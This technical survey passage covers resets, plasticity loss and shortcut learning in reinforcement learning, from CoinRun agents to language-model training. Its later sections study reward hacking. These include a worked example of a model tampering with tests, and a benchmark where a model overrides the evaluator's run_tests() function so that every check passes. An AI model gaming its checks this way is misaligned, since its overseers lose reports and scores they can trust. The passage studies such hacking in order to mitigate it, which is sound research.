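
A higher return on the training task does not show that an agent has dropped a shortcut. Nikishin et al., Hussing et al., and Bordne and Biedenkapp scored agents on their training tasks and did not test for a known shortcut. If a reset helped the CoinRun agent learn more quickly to run right, its score on the original levels would rise, but its reliance on the shortcut would not change.

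The explanations do make different predictions if the coin starts to move partway through training. If the agent has overfitted its early experience, it will keep running right even though its buffer now contains levels where this fails. A reset network would train on old and new levels together, so training would favor following the coin. In this case, forgetting could remove a shortcut that further training leaves in place.

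Lost plasticity can lead to the same behaviour. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version of this explanation by Clare Lyle and colleagues, in which a network stops forming new features and keeps using those it learned from its first data. The paper tests the idea on handwritten digits. Networks first learned from labelled images in which some digits were much more common than others, then continued with reinforcement learning, earning a reward for each correct answer. When this second stage used all digits equally, the networks became able to classify fewer of the test images correctly in at least one of several attempts. This decline did not occur in networks that started the second stage from random weights. Training mainly on the rare digits helped at first, but eventually the networks forgot the common ones.

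If lost plasticity is the problem, however, the agent may not need to forget anything. Plasticity injection restores the ability to learn by adding to the old network:

Q(s) = h_old(s) + h_new(s) − h_copy(s).

The old part stays frozen, the new part starts with random weights and can learn, and the copy keeps the new part's starting weights. The new part and the copy cancel out at first, so the agent's estimates stay the same until the new part learns something. Klein and colleagues recommend the method as a diagnostic tool, because a large improvement after the injection indicates that lost plasticity was holding the agent back. The method could also be used as a diagnostic for shortcuts. If agents with an injection learned to follow the moved coin as well as agents with a reset, erasing the old weights would have contributed nothing.

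If resets help by correcting runaway value estimates, that doesn't tell us whether they would reduce reliance on shortcuts. Running right does bring a high reward in the original levels, so stabilising the critic would give the agent no reason to change. The other two explanations also give no reason to expect improvement if the coin never moves.

Even if the coin moves, the old agent's behaviour determines what goes into the buffer. An agent that always runs right will often miss the coin, so it will store few examples of a better strategy. A result for DrQ suggests that a few may be enough. The task was to swing a pole upright, with a reward only for success. Without resets, one agent learned nothing, even though it had reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts and those successes were in its buffer. With resets, DrQ learned the task almost perfectly. The rare successes did not contradict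 a shortcut, but an agent would need that kind of evidence to abandon one, and this agent could not use it until its network was reset.

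## Fresh networks and behaviour in unseen environments

Many reinforcement-learning agents have no replay buffer. They learn on-policy, training only on experience from their current policy and then discarding it. Early experience can therefore have a lasting effect mainly through the weights. Resetting the weights could remove that effect and might also change how the agents behave in levels they have never seen.

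### Goals that persist from earlier training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested how an agent's history affects what it later pursues. Their agents moved through small mazes, each with a goal object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents trained for 3 million steps, each on a different goal. Copies of them then trained on a second goal for another 3 million steps, which produced 96 more agents.

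The researchers placed each of the 108 agents in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects. They ran 100 episodes per pair and recorded which object the agent reached first. They used these choices to calculate a score for each object, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. Across a larger set of 298 agents, scores based on three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, leaving aside near ties. The agents had fairly consistent preferences, even though training had never required them to choose between most of these objects.

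Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still had a strong preference for blue objects and diamonds compared with an agent trained only on red crosses. Early preferences could also inhibit new ones. If the first goal was red, training on red crosses in the second stage strengthened the preference for red, and the agent valued crosses much less than it would have without the first stage.

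Brown and Young explain both effects with a simple model. An agent's value for an object is the sum of its values for the object's features, and training raises the value of the current goal until it reaches a target. If all features are equally easy to learn and do not affect each other, the update is

w_new = w + [(v* − φ·w) / ‖φ‖²] φ,

where w lists the feature values, φ has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature, and v* is the target. Suppose the target is 2 and all values start at zero.

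| Training history | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the values for blue and diamond persist because training on red crosses never changes them. In the third row, red crosses already have a value of 1 when the second stage begins. Training only has to add 1 more point, and half of it goes to red, so crosses end up with half their usual value.

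The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others. A version based only on an agent's last goal fit the observed choices much worse, with an average error of 0.204 compared with 0.151 for the full model. A version that included both goals but not their order had an error of 0.153, so the order mattered far less than having trained on both.

These results support the case for resetting, but Brown and Young did not reset any agents. An agent given entirely new weights before the second stage would be equivalent to one trained only on the second goal. It would lose its old preferences, but also its ability to find its way through a maze. The two-stage agents seem to have kept that ability, since their reward often fell when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. A useful reset would have to remove the old preferences while preserving this ability.

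New weights would not make the agent's preferences correct, either. An agent that trained only on red crosses strongly preferred cross-shaped objects to red ones, although its training gave no reason to favour shape over colour. Agents were also not penalised for keeping an old preference, because the second-stage mazes contained only the new goal. The study used one kind of network and trained each agent only once, so individual examples are less reliable than the averages.

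### Copying an agent into a new network

Iterated Relearning copies an agent's behaviour into a new network to try to preserve the agent's skill. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues introduced the method in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), after an experiment in which they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 epochs. They altered the training data during the first 1,000 epochs, then trained all the networks on the full set of correctly labelled images for the remaining 1,500.

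| Training data at the start | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels that changed every epoch, gradually corrected | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Fixed wrong labels, gradually corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small share of the images, gradually enlarged | 0.18% | 23.4% |

The altered data had almost no effect on the final training error but raised the test error by up to 8.6 points. Igl and colleagues propose that a network keeps using "legacy features" from its early training if they are good enough for the new data, even when better ones are available. In a follow-up experiment, they measured how useful the early features were by training a new last layer on them. Features that gave about 30% accuracy did little lasting harm, while those that gave about 60% markedly lowered the final result. This is evidence against dead neurons as the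 main cause, because the networks with the least useful early features recovered well.

A new network avoided the problem when the researchers trained it on the old network's answers to the training images instead of the true labels. It reached the test accuracy of a network that had trained on unaltered data throughout.

Iterated Relearning applies this idea to agents:

1. Train an agent, the teacher, by ordinary reinforcement learning.
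2. Create a student network with new random weights.
3. Train the student to imitate the teacher in the situations the teacher encounters. Training one network on another's outputs is called distillation.
4. Discard the teacher and continue reinforcement learning with the student.
5. Repeat, with the student as the new teacher.

The student minimises a combination of four terms:

L = α_π L_π + α_V L_V + L_PG + λ L_TD.

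L_π measures how far the student's action probabilities differ from the teacher's, and L_V does the same for their estimates of future reward. L_PG and L_TD are ordinary reinforcement-learning objectives, calculated from the teacher's experience. In the general method, the weights α_π and α_V fall to zero during distillation, so the student gradually shifts from imitating the teacher to learning from reward alone. The student can train alongside the teacher on the same experience, which avoids collecting more.

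Igl and colleagues tested Iterated Relearning on six games from ProcGen, the collection that includes CoinRun. Agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played levels they had never seen. On average, Iterated Relearning improved scores on the unseen levels, both for PPO, a standard on-policy algorithm, and for a stronger method designed to improve generalisation. In Climber, scores rose on unseen levels but not on training levels, so better training performance alone does not explain the gain. In BigFish, scores rose on both.

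### What a student can inherit

Imitation can also pass on a shortcut. If the coin in CoinRun is always at the far right, an agent that follows the coin and one that runs right take the same actions. A student that copies those actions can't distinguish the two rules.

If the coin sometimes moves and the teacher still ignores it, imitation favours the shortcut. Suppose the coin is behind the character and the teacher moves right with probability 0.95 and left with probability 0.05. A student that copies these probabilities has an imitation loss of zero. One that reverses them, and so usually turns back for the coin, has a loss of

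0.95 ln(0.95 / 0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05 / 0.95) = 2.65.

The reward terms have the opposite effect and matter more as imitation fades. But they also rely on the teacher's experience, in which the character rarely turns back.

Iterated Relearning therefore seems better suited to cases where the teacher has already stopped relying on the shortcut. If the teacher has learned to follow the moved coin but still has features from its earlier training, a student can learn the corrected behaviour without acquiring those features.

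The ProcGen evidence does not settle this, because Igl and colleagues measured scores, not reliance on a known shortcut. They also left CoinRun out of their tests. Earlier CoinRun results had shown almost no improvement on new levels after a brief initial rise. They thought this might mean that a very simple policy already did reasonably well, and running right would be such a policy.

### Full resets and gentler methods on new levels

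Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared several kinds of reset directly. They trained PPO agents in ten rounds, with 100 levels per round, and changed the task between rounds in one of three ways:

- **Shuffled images.** Parts of the picture changed places, in a new arrangement each round.
- **Replaced levels.** New levels took the place of the old ones.
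- **Added levels.** New levels joined the old ones.

Some agents continued training, while others got entirely new weights at the start of each round. Agents with last-layer resets, Shrink & Perturb or plasticity injection fell between these extremes. The researchers also tested methods that act at every training step. Continuous Shrink & Perturb multiplies each weight by 1 − β and adds β times a new random weight. The researchers set β to one millionth, so without further learning a weight would lose half its trained value in about 693,000 updates. Regenerative regularisation penalises the distance between the weights and their starting values.

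Most of the statistical tests concern a simple game in which the agent collects blue jewels and avoids red ones. The next table compares each method with full resets on levels the agents had not trained on, using the change in average reward since the first round. A positive t-value means the method did worse than full resets. The p-value, in brackets, is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two were equally good.

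| Method | Shuffled images | Replaced levels | Added levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training | 3.00 (0.020) | 0.88 (0.404) | 1.23 (0.255) |
| Last-layer reset | 2.45 (0.044) | 0.80 (0.445) | 1.46 (0.183) |
| Plasticity injection | 3.60 (0.007) | 1.44 (0.187) | 1.82 (0.107) |
| Shrink & Perturb | 0.91 (0.391) | −0.78 (0.458) | −1.02 (0.337) |
| Continuous Shrink & Perturb | 2.18 (0.061) | −0.05 (0.965) | −0.53 (0.614) |
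| Regenerative regularisation | 0.01 (0.995) | −0.19 (0.856) | 0.33 (0.748) |
| Layer normalisation | 6.96 (<0.001) | −0.81 (0.443) | 0.44 (0.673) |
| Continuous Shrink & Perturb with layer normalisation | 0.24 (0.820) | −2.35 (0.047) | −1.79 (0.111) |

Continued training did significantly worse than full resets only when the images were shuffled. Juliani and Ash also describe a decline in the other two conditions. The differences are in that direction, but five runs per method were too few to confirm it. Only one method significantly beat full resets, with a p-value of 0.047. With 33 such comparisons on unseen levels, one or two would have a p-value that low by chance.

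Layer normalisation rescales the signals within each layer. With shuffled images, it did about as well as full resets on the training levels (p = 0.454) but far worse on unseen ones. When levels were added, continued training was slightly ahead of full resets on the training levels and slightly behind on the unseen ones, though neither difference was significant.

In CoinRun, the graphs show a gap between continued training and full resets under all three kinds of change. Last-layer resets and plasticity injection did not fully close this gap, although last-layer resets had helped the Atari agents that kept a replay buffer. The most effective methods were layer normalisation, regenerative regularisation and continuous Shrink & Perturb. The last two also led to higher rewards than standard training in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the agent has to explore many rooms, but the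 researchers did not test full resets there.

The poor results for plasticity injection complicate its use as a diagnostic, because lost plasticity may still be the problem when an injection doesn't help. Injection did worse than continued training in all three versions of the jewel game, even where full resets helped. Juliani and Ash applied it only to the final layers, so damage in earlier layers may have remained.

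The unseen CoinRun levels had new layouts, but Juliani and Ash do not report moving the coin away from its usual place. A higher score could therefore come from better jumping or dodging alone.

### Habits that the agent creates

CoinRun's designers created a misleading correlation by placing the coin at the far right, but an agent can also create one by its own behaviour. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. In its main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to reach the goal of the same colour. Once the agent always takes one path after green and another after purple, it no longer needs to remember the signal, because its location indicates which goal is correct.

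The researchers trained PPO agents in this maze, then added ice that made them slip from one path to the other. The agents' average reward fell because they could no longer choose the correct goal. The signal and the memory needed to store it were still available, and the correct answer had not changed.

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives a second example. An agent must collect a key at the left end of a corridor and then open a door at the right end. The corridor has seven locations, numbered 0 to 6, and the agent always starts at location 2. It observes its location and whether it has the key. Once it has learned to fetch the key first, it always has the key when it reaches location 6, so it can ignore whether it has the key there. If it starts at location 6 instead, it tries to open the door without the key.

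Write Φ(s) for the part of the situation s that the agent uses, in this case its location. The policy π confounds the agent's view of the reward if, for some action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a).

The left side is the reward when the agent reaches the location by following its policy. On the right side, "do" means placing the agent there regardless of how it would normally arrive. At location 6, the reward for moving right is 1 on the left side, but 1 or 0 on the right side, depending on whether the agent has the key. The same definition applies if the policy misleads the agent about what happens next.

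Resetting the policy could break such a habit because a new agent behaves differently. Suppose the key is at location 0 and the agent opens the door by moving right from location 6. The fully trained agent never reaches the door before the key, but an agent that moves at random, with no time limit, does so with probability 2/7, or about 29%. Location alone then predicts the reward poorly, so the new agent has a reason to use the information about the key.

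This is a prediction from the mechanism, not an experimental result, and the effect might not last. As the new agent learns to fetch the key, the old correlation returns. Suau and colleagues say habits form after exploration narrows, whereas the primacy bias comes from the agent's first experiences. An agent that is reset and fully retrained could therefore end up with the same habit.

The effect of a reset also depends on what data the agent keeps. A replay buffer that still holds early, varied experience would include visits to the door without the key, and Suau notes that training on data from several policies reduces the risk of policy confounding. A student in Iterated Relearning would see mostly the teacher's usual paths, and its new weights would not help much if it learned from the same confounded experience.

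Suau also proposes a remedy without forgetting. Instead of training on the estimated value of an action, Q(s, a), the agent can train on its advantage, A = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s)), where V is the average value of the situations that look alike to the agent. The advantage can be rewritten as

A = (1 − P)(Q(s, a) − Q̃),

where P is how often this combination of situation and action occurs among those that look alike, and Q̃ is the average value of the others. For a combination that occurs 99% of the time, the factor 1 − P is 0.01, and for one that occurs 1% of the time it is 0.99. Rare experiences, such as arriving without the key, therefore have more influence on each update.

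In three simple environments, agents trained on advantages coped with unfamiliar paths, while those trained on action values did not. But training on advantages cannot amplify situations that the agent never encounters. The PPO agents in the icy maze still failed, even though PPO normally uses advantages. Suau found that details such as the number of samples per update can significantly change what the agent learns to use.

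### Changing the levels instead

The alternative to changing the weights is to change the training levels so that the shortcut fails. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied ways to do this automatically. They use "regret" for the reward an agent misses in a level θ compared with the best possible policy:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

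where V is the expected total reward. Ordinary training maximises the average of V over a fixed mix of levels. If the coin is somewhere unusual in 1% of levels, and the most an agent can earn in any level is 1 point, ignoring the coin costs at most 0.01 points on average. Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy with the smallest regret on the worst possible mix of levels. For an agent that ignores the coin, the worst mix consists of levels where this matters most, so the cost could rise to a full point.

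The researchers prove that a policy that is nearly optimal by this standard is also nearly optimal under any other mix of the available levels. They also prove that in ordinary training, a policy that follows the shortcut can still count as nearly optimal if levels exposing the shortcut are rare enough. A reset does not change this, because the new network trains on the same mix of levels.

In practice, the training program estimates the agent's regret on each level and repeats the levels where regret is high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such methods in maze games. One only replays levels it has already come across, and the other also makes small changes to them. In one game, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. Ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere, while the regret-based methods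 taught agents to find the cheese when only 1% did. In a second game, where the cheese usually sits on a dish, ordinary training also succeeded when the cheese was off the dish in 1% of the levels.

The methods depend on good estimates of regret. In a third game, the mouse collects keys and opens chests, and the shortcut is to collect more keys than it needs. In this game, the method that alters levels did worse than ordinary training when it estimated the best possible reward from the agent's own attempts. When the researchers supplied the exact best reward, the same method was robust in all three games, even when as few as 0.001% of levels exposed the shortcut. With no such levels, it helped only if its changes could create them. The approach also requires a correct reward in those levels.

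Resets could still help once the levels change. In Brown and Young's mazes, an established preference could inhibit a new one, so an agent that has spent a long time running right might be slow to value the coin, even when many levels reward reaching it. To test this, researchers could start moving the coin partway through training and reset only some of the agents. Brown and Young, Igl and colleagues, and Juliani and Ash do not report such a test.

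## Resets in the reinforcement learning of language models

An agent in CoinRun can start again from random weights because it can relearn everything it needs from the game. A language model cannot. It learns language from a huge amount of text (pretraining) before reinforcement learning begins, and random weights would erase that too. Researchers therefore return the model to an earlier state that already contains this knowledge, or leave its weights alone and reset something else. They use the word "reset" for three different operations:

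| Operation | Effect on the current policy | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the weights back | It returns part or all of the way to the model from which training began | Nothing, unless the method adds other changes |
| Replacing the reference policy | None at first | A recent copy of the policy becomes the new reference, and the optimiser starts again with empty records |
| Rolling back to a checkpoint | It returns to a version saved before training went wrong | The optimiser's records return to the same point |

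Resets can also be used during pretraining. In 2023, Yihong Chen and colleagues repeatedly reset a model's embeddings, the layer that turns pieces of text into numbers, and the finished model adapted faster to new languages. This is evidence that resets make relearning easier, but it doesn't show that they reduce reliance on shortcuts.

### A shortcut that the reward favours

A calculation shows how the three operations differ. Suppose a model has two ways of handling coding tasks. The honest method succeeds half the time, so its average reward is 0.5. The shortcut is to tamper with the tests, which always earns a reward of 1. Before reinforcement learning, the model uses the shortcut in 10% of its responses.

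Training maximises the average reward minus β times the drift from the reference policy. The policy that does this best is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β),

where y is a response and r(y) its reward. Dividing this expression for the shortcut by the same expression for the honest method gives

odds of the shortcut = odds in the reference × exp((1 − 0.5) / β).

With β = 0.5, a round of training multiplies the reference policy's odds of using the shortcut by e, or about 2.72. The odds rise from 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111 to 0.302, a share of 23%. If the reference stays fixed, the penalty holds the share at 23% however long training continues. If the current policy becomes the new reference after each round, the share keeps growing.

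| Round | Share of the shortcut, original reference | Share of the shortcut, reference replaced after each round |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 23% | 45% |
| 3 | 23% | 69% |
| 4 | 23% | 86% |

Returning the policy to the original model removes what training added, so shortcut use falls back to 10%. But the formula contains only the reference and the reward, not the starting weights, so training again with the same reward brings shortcut use back to 23%. If the reference has already moved to 23%, resetting only the policy lets training raise shortcut use to 45%. After a rollback to a checkpoint, the shortcut likewise returns unless the reward or the training settings change.

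The shortcut would spread more slowly if the difference in reward were smaller. If the honest method succeeded 80% of the time, one round would raise the shortcut's share from 10% to only 14%. A reset that erases coding skill makes the honest method succeed less often, so it also removes some of the protection against the shortcut.

### Moving the weights back

In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a language model several times on each batch of data without causing the primacy bias that Nikishin and colleagues had found in other agents. They first trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model on one small batch 200 times, then on the remaining data as usual. Its score on mathematics questions never caught up with that of a model trained normally throughout.

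Their method, LoRR, is an addition to preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common version. For each batch of problems, LoRR repeats these steps three times:

1. The model writes five responses to each problem. A separate reward model scores them, and the best and the worst form a pair. For some problems, the method uses a pair based on the original data instead.
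2. The weights move towards their values before training.
3. The model trains on the pairs with a mixture of DPO and direct imitation of the better response.
4. The updated model becomes the new reference policy.

The rule in the second step is

θ ← αθ + (1 − α)θ_init,

with α = 0.5 by default. It resembles Shrink & Perturb, but θ_init is the original language model and not a set of random weights. By default, LoRR applies the rule only to the output projections, the weights that combine the results within each attention layer.

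The next table shows the average score on six mathematics benchmarks with DPO. The third column of scores comes from three rounds of training on newly written responses, without resets.

| Model | Before training | DPO | Three rounds of DPO | DPO with LoRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.55 | 26.05 | 27.20 | 28.35 |
| Phi-3 mini | 23.42 | 22.22 | 22.17 | 23.70 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 37.12 | 37.13 | 36.88 | 37.95 |

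LoRR also changes the data and the training objective, so these gains do not measure the effect of the weight reset alone. A separate experiment comes closer to isolating that effect by varying only α. With α = 1, the weights do not move back.

| α | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full return) | 38.3 | 35.3 |
| 0.25 | 42.1 | 36.5 |
| 0.5 | 43.0 | 37.9 |
| 0.75 | 43.6 | 36.1 |
| 1 (no return) | 41.7 | 36.1 |

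Moving the chosen weights halfway back added 1.3 points on one benchmark and 1.8 on the other, while moving them all the way back did worse than no reset. The choice of weights also mattered, since moving all layers halfway back gave only 37.8 on GSM8K and 36.5 on MATH.

The benefit was less consistent in larger experiments. Liu and colleagues tried LoRR on five sizes of Qwen3 and compared its average score on the same two benchmarks with ordinary DPO's. LoRR scored more than 12 points higher with the largest model, which has 14 billion weights, but slightly lower with the 1.7-billion-weight model and 2.4 points lower with the 8-billion-weight model.

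A stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model may achieve much of the same effect. For Qwen2.5, DPO with its best penalty setting averaged 39.6 and LoRR averaged 39.9. But the paper's main results give LoRR 37.95 with the same model and benchmarks, which would put it behind DPO. Almost all of the difference between LoRR's two scores comes from two small competition benchmarks, where it amounts to about four problems.

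Liu and colleagues also looked for signs of lost plasticity. After 200 steps, 59% of the Llama model's neurons were dormant with ordinary DPO, compared with 17% with LoRR. But the weights were almost equally far from their original values under the two methods (0.908 and 0.909), even though LoRR had repeatedly pulled them back during training.

The same could happen with a shortcut. If the reward model overrates responses that use it, LoRR will keep selecting them as the preferred response in a pair, and the moving reference will let them become more common. Liu and colleagues suspect that fewer repetitions would work better for tasks with ambiguous answers, where a model might fit errors in the reward. They measured scores in mathematics and question answering but did not measure reliance on a known shortcut.

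### Replacing the reference policy

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used resets to keep a model improving during very long training. As the policy moves away from a fixed reference, the penalty can come to dominate the objective, so that each update achieves less. The researchers therefore replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy,

π_ref ← π_θ,

and restarted the optimiser. The policy itself forgot nothing.

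The researchers trained a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The reward came from programs that checked the answers. Training took about 16,000 GPU hours over eight consecutive runs. They had no fixed schedule for resets and usually made one when validation scores fell or stopped improving.

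After the first run became unstable, the researchers reset the reference model and the optimiser and continued with the same settings, and validation scores kept improving. When they extended the first run without a reset, its score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. This comparison favours the reset, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the new reference model and how much from the restarted optimiser. It also doesn't include a run with a weaker penalty and no reset, although the worked example suggests that weakening the penalty would have much the same effect as the reset.

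By the end of the eighth run, the model had gained 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Later runs also had new data, a changed reward, more responses per problem and room for longer responses, so it is unclear how much of these gains came from the resets. Some of the improvement on puzzles came from better answer formatting, because the original model often put its answers in the wrong kind of markers and so failed even easy problems.

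During the third run, the model began to repeat its answers without ending the response. The researchers dealt with this by adding a reward penalty for responses that did not end properly.

*Scaling Up RL* credits the drift penalty with reducing overfitting to "spurious reward signals". Replacing the reference weakens this protection, because the policy is no longer penalized for the distance it has already moved. But the protection was already weak, because *Scaling Up RL* sets β to only 0.0001. In the worked example, that value would multiply the shortcut's odds by e⁵⁰⁰⁰ in a single round, so the best policy would use the shortcut almost every time even with the original reference. Real training stops long before it reaches such a policy, so the path training takes may matter more than the formula's end point.

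According to the formula, k rounds with penalty β should end at the same policy as one round with penalty β/k. In the worked example, three rounds with β = 0.5 match one with β = 0.167. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two approaches using a learned reward model and a separate measure of the true reward. After 1,200 steps, the reward-model scores were in roughly the same range with and without resets, as the formula predicts, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The paper concludes that the end point cannot explain this difference and looks for the reason in the course of training. The result is direct evidence that replacing the reference can reduce the gap between measured and true reward, but it doesn't show that doing so removes any particular shortcut.

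*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested resets in two of its comparison methods. These methods penalised a policy for moving away from a fixed reference, which might have prevented the policy from becoming good enough. Replacing the reference after every iteration did not substantially improve the true reward. The paper's own method, which corrects the reward function, remained the best in every environment.

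### Coverage collapse

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a theoretical reason for replacing the reference. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model actually produces, so the theory measures how easily a policy π produces an optimal one:

C_π = E_x [ 1 / π(Y*_x | x) ].

Here x is a prompt, Y*_x is the set of responses with the highest reward, and E_x is the average over prompts. A low C_π means good coverage. If a model gives an optimal response 20% of the time, C_π = 5, because the model needs five attempts on average to produce one.

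Coverage can get worse while the average reward improves. Consider REINFORCE, a basic algorithm from which those commonly used for language models derive. If each response y has its own adjustable parameter, and J is the current average reward, an update with step size 1 changes that parameter by

π(y) · (r(y) − J).

The change is proportional to how often the model already gives the response. Suppose the model gives the best response, which has a reward of 1, 20% of the time. It gives a slightly worse one, with a reward of 0.95, 70% of the time, and a bad one, with a reward of 0, 10% of the time.

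| | Best response | Slightly worse response | Bad response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 20.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% | 0.865 |
| After the update | 19.8% | 71.4% | 8.8% | 0.876 |

The slightly worse response gains more probability because it is more common. In this small case, the best response eventually recovers, but Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases it first becomes so rare that recovery takes exponentially long.

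Their theorem concerns a single prompt, with a separate parameter for each response and exact updates, so chance plays no part. The original model has good coverage (C at most 6), the rewards are at most 1 and the step size is at most 1/5. For any ε up to 1/64, the theorem establishes that there is a task with these properties in which, before the policy comes within ε of the best possible reward and stays there, its coverage reaches a value of order

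exp(1/√ε),

up to a constant factor in the exponent. The number of updates needed grows at least in proportion to this value. This holds with any strength of penalty for drifting from the original model, or with none. To come within ε of the best reward, the penalty must itself be weak, of order ε, and such a weak penalty doesn't stop the best response from becoming rare. The theorem does not establish that this happens in every task, though Huang and colleagues expect it to persist under the more complicated conditions of real training.

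Replacing the reference makes it possible to use a strong penalty. Each round's improvement is then small and safe, but many rounds together can still reach the best policy. For versions of several widely used algorithms, Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples and updates needed depends on the original model's coverage, not on how bad coverage might become later. The proofs assume that training adjusts only a linear layer on top of fixed pretrained features. They also treat each response as a single action with a single reward, so they don't cover agents that act over many steps.

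The theorem's "best" response is the one with the highest measured reward. If a common shortcut earns slightly less than a rare but better method, as in the table above, replacing the reference could keep the better method from disappearing. But if the shortcut earns the most, the theorem guarantees efficient progress towards the shortcut, as happens in the worked example.

### Rolling back to a checkpoint

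In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a rollback while training an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web and examining images. The agent was based on Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion weights, and could use tools in up to 75 turns per question. Another language model scored the agent's answers against the correct ones.

Later in training, the agent's choices became much less varied and its results stopped improving. To detect this automatically, the training program tracks entropy, a measure of how varied the agent's choices are. Write H_u for the average entropy over recent updates at step u, and a_u for the average answer score. The program registers a collapse if

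H_{u−w} − H_u ≥ δ_H and |a_u − a_{u−w}| ≤ δ_a

for several checks in a row, where w is the number of updates between the two averages and the δs are chosen thresholds. In other words, entropy has fallen sharply while the score has barely changed.

The program then restores the policy and the optimiser state from the last checkpoint before the collapse. Long-MDR also raises the entropy bonus to 0.005 and lowers the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ so that the agent does not repeat the same training. NVIDIA's method instead keeps the policy and clears the optimiser state.

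In the main experiment, training resumed from step 20 and continued to step 25. Entropy recovered, and the agent did better on validation questions than in the original continuation. It reached 42.3% on BrowseComp-V³, a test of web research with images, with all 75 turns available. With a limit of 50 turns, the final model scored 35.7%, the highest of the similarly sized agents compared.

The main results do not include a run that isolates the effect of the rollback. One useful control would apply the larger bonus and lower learning rate to the collapsed policy without restoring the checkpoint. If the policy recovered equally well, the rollback would be unnecessary. A second control would restore the checkpoint and leave the bonus and learning rate unchanged.

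The trigger has a more basic weakness as a defence against shortcuts. It activates only when the score levels off, but a model's measured reward usually rises when it discovers a way to cheat. By the time the score levelled off, the latest checkpoint might already contain the shortcut. Tai and colleagues instead addressed known bad habits through the reward, for example by subtracting 0.1 for repeating a search and for getting stuck in repeated phrases on a question the agent failed.

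The entropy bonus can also work in either direction. In the worked example, a bonus with weight τ changes the best policy to

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^{β/(β+τ)} · exp(r(y) / (β + τ)).

With β and τ both at 0.5, a shortcut that starts at 10% rises to 35% with the bonus and 23% without it, because the bonus favours rare responses. A shortcut that has already reached 69% rises to 71% with the bonus and 86% without it. Tai and colleagues used a much smaller bonus, and a real model chooses among far more than two responses, but encouraging variety does not by itself favour honest behaviour.

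### Testing resets against a known loophole

Programs that reward a model by checking its answers can fail. Wang and colleagues, for example, list agents rewriting the tests meant to check their code as a form of reward hacking. *Scaling Up RL*, however, describes rewards from answer-checking programs as free of the weaknesses of learned reward models.

Researchers have built a benchmark around a loophole of this kind. The model solves LeetCode programming exercises, and the evaluator checks each solution by calling a function named run_tests(). If the model's response defines a function with the same name, that function replaces the evaluator's, so the model can write one that always passes. The prompt names the function but doesn't hint that it can be replaced.

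The first experiments used Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. Before reinforcement learning, it cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its responses. It found the loophole after 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps. On new exercises, about 79% of the trained model's responses passed only because of the replaced function, and another 14% were correct but replaced the function anyway. The benchmark's two controls, the original model and a model trained the same way without the loophole, both had cheating rates near zero, so confusion about the prompt cannot explain the result.

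The benchmark compared three kinds of intervention:

- **Penalties** lowered the reward for responses that a monitor identified as cheating. With a perfect monitor, cheating stayed at about 0%.
- **Screening** removed such responses from training. With a perfect monitor, cheating rose to 0.9%, because attempts to replace the function in otherwise correct answers continued to spread.
- **Inoculation prompting** told the model during training that the cheating was acceptable, so that it would not carry the habit over to ordinary prompts. Some runs had little cheating afterwards, but others learned the loophole almost completely.

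None of the three is a reset, but the design would be well suited to testing one because it counts cheating separately from correct solutions. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a similar loophole and trains with ten different random seeds, which would help distinguish a reset's effect from chance. *SimHack* (2026) also has a version of the loophole. It samples 1,024 responses to each exercise before reinforcement learning to estimate how often the model already cheats and how often it finds a correct solution. These rates correspond to the shortcut's starting share and the honest method's success in the worked example.

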